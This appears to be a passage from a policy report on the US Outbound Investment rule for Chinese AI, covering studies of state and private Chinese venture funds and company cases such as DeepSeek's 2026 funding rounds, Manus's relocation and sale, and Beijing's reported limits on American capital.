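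Independent funds became about 2.1 to 2.2 percentage points less likely to invest in a hard-hit industry in any given quarter, a very large drop given that the average for all funds was around 3%. For government-backed funds, the drop was 0.3 to 0.6 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Their chances of cashing out through a stock-market listing had worsened as much as those of independent funds, so they seem to have kept investing for policy reasons rather than profit.

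State funds mostly kept investing while others left, which made the fall in investment smaller but didn't make up for it. Chen and colleagues call the state funds substitutes for independent ones, and their share of new manufacturing deals rose from under 20% to over 30%. But that share can rise without any extra state deals. If 20 of 100 deals involve state funds and 33 of the private deals disappear, the state share rises to about 30%.

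The state funds did change which companies they backed, taking part in fewer first rounds and favoring existing start-ups with more patents. Start-ups in areas with more state venture money also filed more patents during the trade war, perhaps because they were competing for that money. If state funds behave the same way in AI, established labs should be fine, but new companies, which American investors were most active in backing, would have more trouble.

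The study applies only partly to AI. It covers manufacturing and leaves out funds that invest in foreign currencies, so it doesn't measure what happens when American investors leave. Tariffs also made the companies less profitable, which gave every private investor a reason to withdraw, whereas an investment ban removes one group of investors and leaves a company's sales at home unchanged. Chinese private funds should therefore be more willing to invest than they were in 2018, and the study may understate how easily AI companies can replace American money.

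State money also has problems. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Ngor Luong (2024), then at CSET, said the government typically promises 20% to 30% of a government guidance fund's target and tries to attract the rest from others. The "private" partners are often state-owned companies and banks. She also reported corruption, waste and poor coordination. Many regions had set up AI funds despite having few local AI companies.

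Many Chinese fund managers would rather avoid the state's money. Colonnelli, Li and Liu (2023), in *Investing with the Government*, ran an experiment in 2019 with 688 managers of venture capital and private equity funds. Each manager rated 20 profiles of hypothetical investors in their fund. The researchers randomly varied the investors' size, location and government ties. The managers had a reason to answer honestly because Zero2IPO promised to introduce them to real investors who matched their preferences.

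On average, the managers disliked investors with government ties, mainly because they feared political interference in their decisions. Managers of the best-performing private funds disliked them most. According to SCCEI's *Do China’s Venture Capital and Private Equity Firms Welcome State Investment?*, a Stanford summary of the experiment, the average manager would give up nearly $70 million in potential investment to avoid government-linked money.

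So an AI company that replaces an American fund with a state fund may well get a worse partner. The participants in the experiment were fund managers rather than start-ups, though, and a manager who dislikes state money may still take it when nothing else is available. The managers' dislike was stronger in new technology industries, which suggests that it applies to AI. But they didn't mind local governments, which can help young companies with permits and tax breaks and run many of the guidance funds.

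### Isolating the program's effect

None of these studies estimates the effect of the Outbound program itself. A good estimate would need something like the trade-war study's design, comparing companies that the rule covers with similar companies that it doesn't, using data on both from before and after January 2025.

Researchers could compare Chinese AI start-ups that had American investors before the rule with those that never did. If the first group then raised less money, or raised it later or at lower valuations, the rule might be the reason. A third group, such as biotechnology start-ups that lost their American investors without any ban, would help separate the rule's effect from that of Americans' general retreat from China. To learn whether the rule slows AI development, researchers would also have to track hiring, computing power and the quality of models, since a company can lose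 an investor and still develop AI just as quickly.

Several things would get in the way:

- Investors knew that a rule was coming from August 2023 at the latest, so the "before" period should end well before 2025.
- DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI in January 2025, the same month that the rule took effect. A surge of interest could hide the damage from the ban.
- In late April 2026, Beijing told several leading AI companies not to accept American capital without permission, as Lazarus reported. Both governments now restrict some of the same investments, and lifting one restriction might change nothing.
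- The Treasury's 2026 proposal would add biotechnology, which would spoil it as a comparison group.

Comparing 2025 to 2024 is also problematic because American investment was already so low that the rule could hardly reduce it further. The rule's main effect on funding may be to keep Americans from coming back now that Chinese AI companies are attractive again. The OECD estimates that US venture investors put $124 billion into AI companies worldwide in 2025. If they had moved 1% of that to China, Chinese AI companies would have raised another $1.2 billion, about 9% more than they did. Whether Americans would have done so without the rule is a guess, but the return of other foreign investors makes it plausible.

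## Company cases: DeepSeek, Manus and labs with American investors

Company histories sometimes show what a lab asked of its investors or got from them besides money, which funding totals can't show. Critics of the Outbound program often cite DeepSeek, which built leading models without American investors. The case of Manus, a start-up with an American investor, shows more about how far the rule reaches in practice.

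### DeepSeek before outside investors

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by computer. Liang Wenfeng founded both. High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would expand into AI and set up DeepSeek as a separate research group a month later. The fund still managed about $8 billion in early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). High-Flyer paid for all of DeepSeek's work until 2026, as Dina (2026) reported in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

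The lab also started with plenty of hardware. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, a translation of an interview that Liang gave in July 2024, describes it as the only Chinese company outside the technology giants with a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips. Asked about fundraising plans, Liang replied that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

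Another remark in the interview supports the case for the rule. Liang said that Chinese companies lacked the confidence and the knowledge of how to organize talented people that innovation requires, rather than capital. An experienced investor might teach a founder some of that. But DeepSeek learned it without such an investor, and nobody on the team behind its V2 model had returned to China from overseas.

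### The two funding rounds of 2026

DeepSeek took its first outside money in June 2026 and raised twice as much in October.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount raised | About 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) | About 105.5 billion yuan (nearly $16 billion) |
| Value of the company afterwards | About 400 billion yuan | About 615.5 billion yuan |
| Liang's own contribution | About 20 billion yuan | None reported |
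| Tencent (internet company) | About 10 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |
| CATL (battery maker) and its funds | About 5 billion yuan | 10 billion yuan |

The table draws on 郑's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (2026), a Chinese news report, and Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026). The dollar figures come from Yang, Liu and Osawa's *DeepSeek Closes Record $7 Billion-Plus Funding with Unusual Deal Structure* (2026) and The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. Excluding Liang's own contribution, the two rounds raised roughly $20 billion, more than the $13.9 billion in venture capital that the OECD estimates all Chinese AI companies together received in 2025.

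The other backers in June included the internet companies NetEase and JD.com, the venture firms Monolith and IDG Capital, and a state AI fund. The October round had 31 partners, and more of the money came from state-linked companies than in June. China Mobile and an arm of Citic Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the October money, or 8 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Neither 郑 nor Yicai Global identifies any backer as American. A little American money may have reached DeepSeek indirectly, because Americans can own shares in Tencent.

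DeepSeek seems to have kept foreign money out on purpose. *DeepSeek Financing Story* (Liu, 2026) reported that the June round accepted only yuan. HongShan, the former Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia, stayed out, reportedly because of concerns about its overseas backers. By Liu's account, another prominent investor missed the deal because it had sold stakes to backers from the Middle East. The American rule doesn't restrict Middle Eastern money, so it doesn't explain that case. Liu relied on unnamed people in the industry, and some of this is rumor.

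The terms also gave investors little chance to help run the lab. Most June investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang controls. They got no votes and could not sell for five years, though they got financial information and priority in later rounds, according to Sun (2026). The exception was the state AI fund, which supplied only about 2% of the money. October's investors got no votes either. Most of those who joined in June had never met Liang before an online meeting in mid-May, when the list of investors was nearly settled. His main demand was that they not poach his staff. DeepSeek was seeking cash, and perhaps some useful business ties. It would hardly have chosen these terms if it had wanted the coaching that defenders of the rule describe.

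DeepSeek didn't seem to need the money urgently either. In July it told some prospective investors that the second round was on hold, partly because Liang was annoyed that his comments at the May meeting had leaked, as Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. It was then seeking at least 10 billion yuan, and three months later it raised about ten times that minimum.

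### Chips, money and rising costs

Liang's 2024 remark is partly out of date. He had no plans to raise money but changed his mind within two years, and Fan and Li report that he wanted the second funding round partly to pay for more computing capacity. Competition from ByteDance, Moonshot AI and other well-funded rivals also pushed him to raise money, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is Liang's long-term goal.

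But he still considered computing power the biggest constraint. At the May meeting he said the main gap with the United States was access to resources rather than technical know-how, The Standard reported, citing a transcript in Chinese media. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) draws the same conclusion about China's top labs in general. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the leaked transcript.

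A lab can be short of computing power because it can't afford chips or because it can't find any to buy. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Huawei allocated 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek, fewer than it sold to larger internet companies. Liang reportedly said that those rivals needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant chips", presumably ones covered by US export controls. More money would help DeepSeek buy noncompliant chips, but it wouldn't increase Huawei's production this year.

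Suppose that 100,000 advanced chips reach China in a year, whatever the price. A lab that loses an American investor because of the Outbound program may be outbid for some of them, but another Chinese lab then gets those chips, so the country's total computing power stays the same. Funding affects that total only if higher prices bring in more chips, through smuggling, rented data centers abroad or new domestic production.

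Chip controls can also make the loss of investment more harmful. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) argue in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* that the controls raised the cost and uncertainty of developing AI in China. If the same amount of computing costs more there, labs need more money to buy it. They also note that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules of the time. DeepSeek, the lab that did best under the controls, therefore still depended on American hardware, although it had no American investors.

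A lack of money may also have limited DeepSeek's supply of training data. In excerpts of the leaked transcript translated by Momentum Asia, Liang says that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much expert labeling as American labs and that half of its core researchers were labeling data themselves. When an investor asked whether the new funds would fix this, he answered that the existing capital was enough to expand as fast as possible and that time was the bottleneck. The two answers don't fit together well, but they suggest that a lack of money had held DeepSeek back earlier and was no longer the main obstacle by 2026.

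### Other labs and their investors

DeepSeek disproves the claim that a leading Chinese lab needs American money or advice. But it is weak evidence about the typical start-up, because few founders own a hedge fund or begin with 10,000 advanced chips. And people discuss DeepSeek because it succeeded, while a start-up that closed in 2024 because it couldn't find an early backer left nothing to cite.

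According to the introduction to Liang's 2024 interview, DeepSeek was the only one of seven Chinese start-ups building large models that had not raised capital. Liang said the other six were all burning money, and he expected two or three to survive. Those six companies needed investors, although not necessarily American ones.

By contrast, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had American investors early. The trading firm Susquehanna invested in 2012, when the company was new, and other American investors followed. ByteDance is now one of DeepSeek's strongest competitors and can pay for AI research from its profits. A ban today can't undo the help it got from those early investors. ByteDance's success fits the view that American investors help most when a company is young, but nobody knows how it would have done with Chinese investors alone.

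Zhipu and MiniMax, two developers of large models, are listed in Hong Kong. In mid-June 2026, Zhipu was worth $95 billion and MiniMax $17.7 billion, according to Jiang. The Outbound program doesn't stop Americans from buying these shares, because it exempts publicly traded securities. The exemption matters most for Zhipu, because the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in January 2025, and under the current rule an American fund could not have bought a stake in it privately. Other US sanctions or a cautious broker could still block a purchase.

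When Americans buy listed shares, the money goes to whoever sold them. The company benefits if demand pushes up the price, because it can then raise more money by issuing new shares.

The exemption is likely to matter more over time. Moonshot AI, which investors valued at $30 billion in June, has considered going public, and DeepSeek has hired Citic Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. As the biggest labs go public, the rule will mainly restrict investment in younger companies, which resemble DeepSeek least and are most likely to benefit from an American investor's help.

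### Manus and its move abroad

Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users. The Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark invested $75 million in Manus in the first half of 2025, a few months after the American rule took effect. The Treasury then asked Benchmark whether the rule covered the deal, according to a briefing by the law firm Proskauer on the legal news site Mondaq.

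Benchmark would have had to report the deal if Manus had developed its own AI models, but perhaps not if Manus had only built a product on existing ones. It was also unclear whether Manus counted as Chinese, because its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands and it had staff in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China. Proskauer expected Benchmark to argue that it had taken legal advice before investing and didn't need to notify anyone. The 2026 proposal's wider definitions of AI and of a Chinese company would make that argument harder to defend.

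The rule didn't stop Benchmark from investing in Manus, and the inquiry came only afterwards. But Manus also left China. It dissolved its original Chinese company, moved its core team to Singapore and set up a new holding structure there and in the Cayman Islands. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) says Manus raised its American money after this restructuring. However, Proskauer's briefing still listed staff in China after Benchmark had invested, so at least part of the move must have come later.

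Meta then agreed to buy Manus for about $2 billion. China's state planning agency, the NDRC, opened a security review, and in April 2026 it ordered the companies to undo the deal. Morgan Lewis calls this the first publicly confirmed case of China using its foreign investment review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. The NDRC looked at where the engineers had developed the technology and ignored the company's relocation.

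Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises such investors, thinks the American rule encourages moves like this one. Pension funds and other large backers worry about exposure to China and press the venture funds that manage their money. The funds then require start-ups with Chinese origins to restructure before investing. Their contracts may require key staff to leave China, or the company to stop serving Chinese customers. Some also require the company to buy back the investor's shares if regulators take action against it. The rule can therefore affect companies it may not legally cover.

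None of this seems to have slowed Manus, which found a buyer within about a year. But China loses engineers when a start-up moves to Singapore, even if the start-up does well, so the program could slow AI development inside China without leaving any company short of money. The size of the effect depends on how many teams leave because of the rule. Morgan Lewis says that several high-profile AI companies have followed the pattern but gives no count, and some founders would have gone anyway to be closer to foreign customers.

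Manus is also some evidence that American investors offer something valuable. Its founders took American money and moved their company abroad while Chinese investors were still funding AI start-ups. They may have wanted Benchmark's contacts and a route to an American buyer. But there is no public evidence that Benchmark arranged the sale to Meta or improved the product.

The contrast with DeepSeek suggests that judging the rule by the labs that remain in China can be misleading. Founders who want American investors have more reason to leave than those who can do without them. The remaining labs will then seem to manage well without American help, partly because the companies that valued it most have left.

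### Beijing's restrictions on American money

While Washington was limiting American investment in Chinese AI, Beijing apparently began to limit it too. The NDRC and other agencies had told several private technology companies, including Moonshot AI, to refuse American capital unless the government explicitly approved it, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026).

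The NDRC denied Bloomberg's report on May 22. "We have never required Chinese technology companies not to accept foreign investment," its spokesperson Li Chao said, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. She added that foreign investment must comply with Chinese law and not harm national security. Her statement denies a ban on foreign money, but Bloomberg had described an approval requirement for American money. Officials can also give such guidance informally, without issuing a rule. Bloomberg's account is plausible, particularly since the NDRC had just blocked the Manus deal, but no published order confirms it.

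If the account is right, one explanation is that Beijing thinks, as critics of the American program do, that Chinese AI companies can do without the money. A government that feared a shortage of capital would probably not turn investors away from its leading labs. DeepSeek's October round supports this explanation, since it raised about $16 billion without any known American backer.

The other explanation is that Beijing fears losing technology and control. Bloomberg linked the guidance to Manus, which took American investment, then moved abroad and was sold to an American company. An approval requirement also fits this explanation, because it lets officials turn away investors who might take a company out of China and admit those who wouldn't. If so, Beijing's concern is the opposite of Washington's, which is that American investors bring know-how into China.

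Both explanations could be true, since a country with plenty of capital can be selective about who supplies it. But the timing suggests that fear of losing technology was the immediate motive. Chinese AI companies already had ample funding before 2026, and the reported guidance came only after the sale of Manus. The guidance is therefore weak evidence that Beijing considers American investors useless. Officials might value an investor's contacts and still decide that the risk of losing a company is too high.

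Beijing's actions make it harder to measure the effect of the American rule. If an American fund declines to invest in Moonshot AI's next round, the reason could be the Treasury's rule, the NDRC's guidance or the fund's own doubts about China.

The two governments' policies may also have influenced each other. If the American rule helped push Manus to Singapore, and the sale of Manus led Beijing to restrict American money, then the rule indirectly caused part of the effect of Beijing's restrictions. Morgan Lewis expects Chinese policy to affect American policy too, because China gave US regulators a reason to keep treating companies that leave as Chinese when it claimed authority over one of them. A study that compared investment before and after January 2025 would mix these effects together. Researchers could end their data before the spring of 2026, when the reported guidance began, but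 they would then have only about 15 months in which to detect any effect of the American rule.
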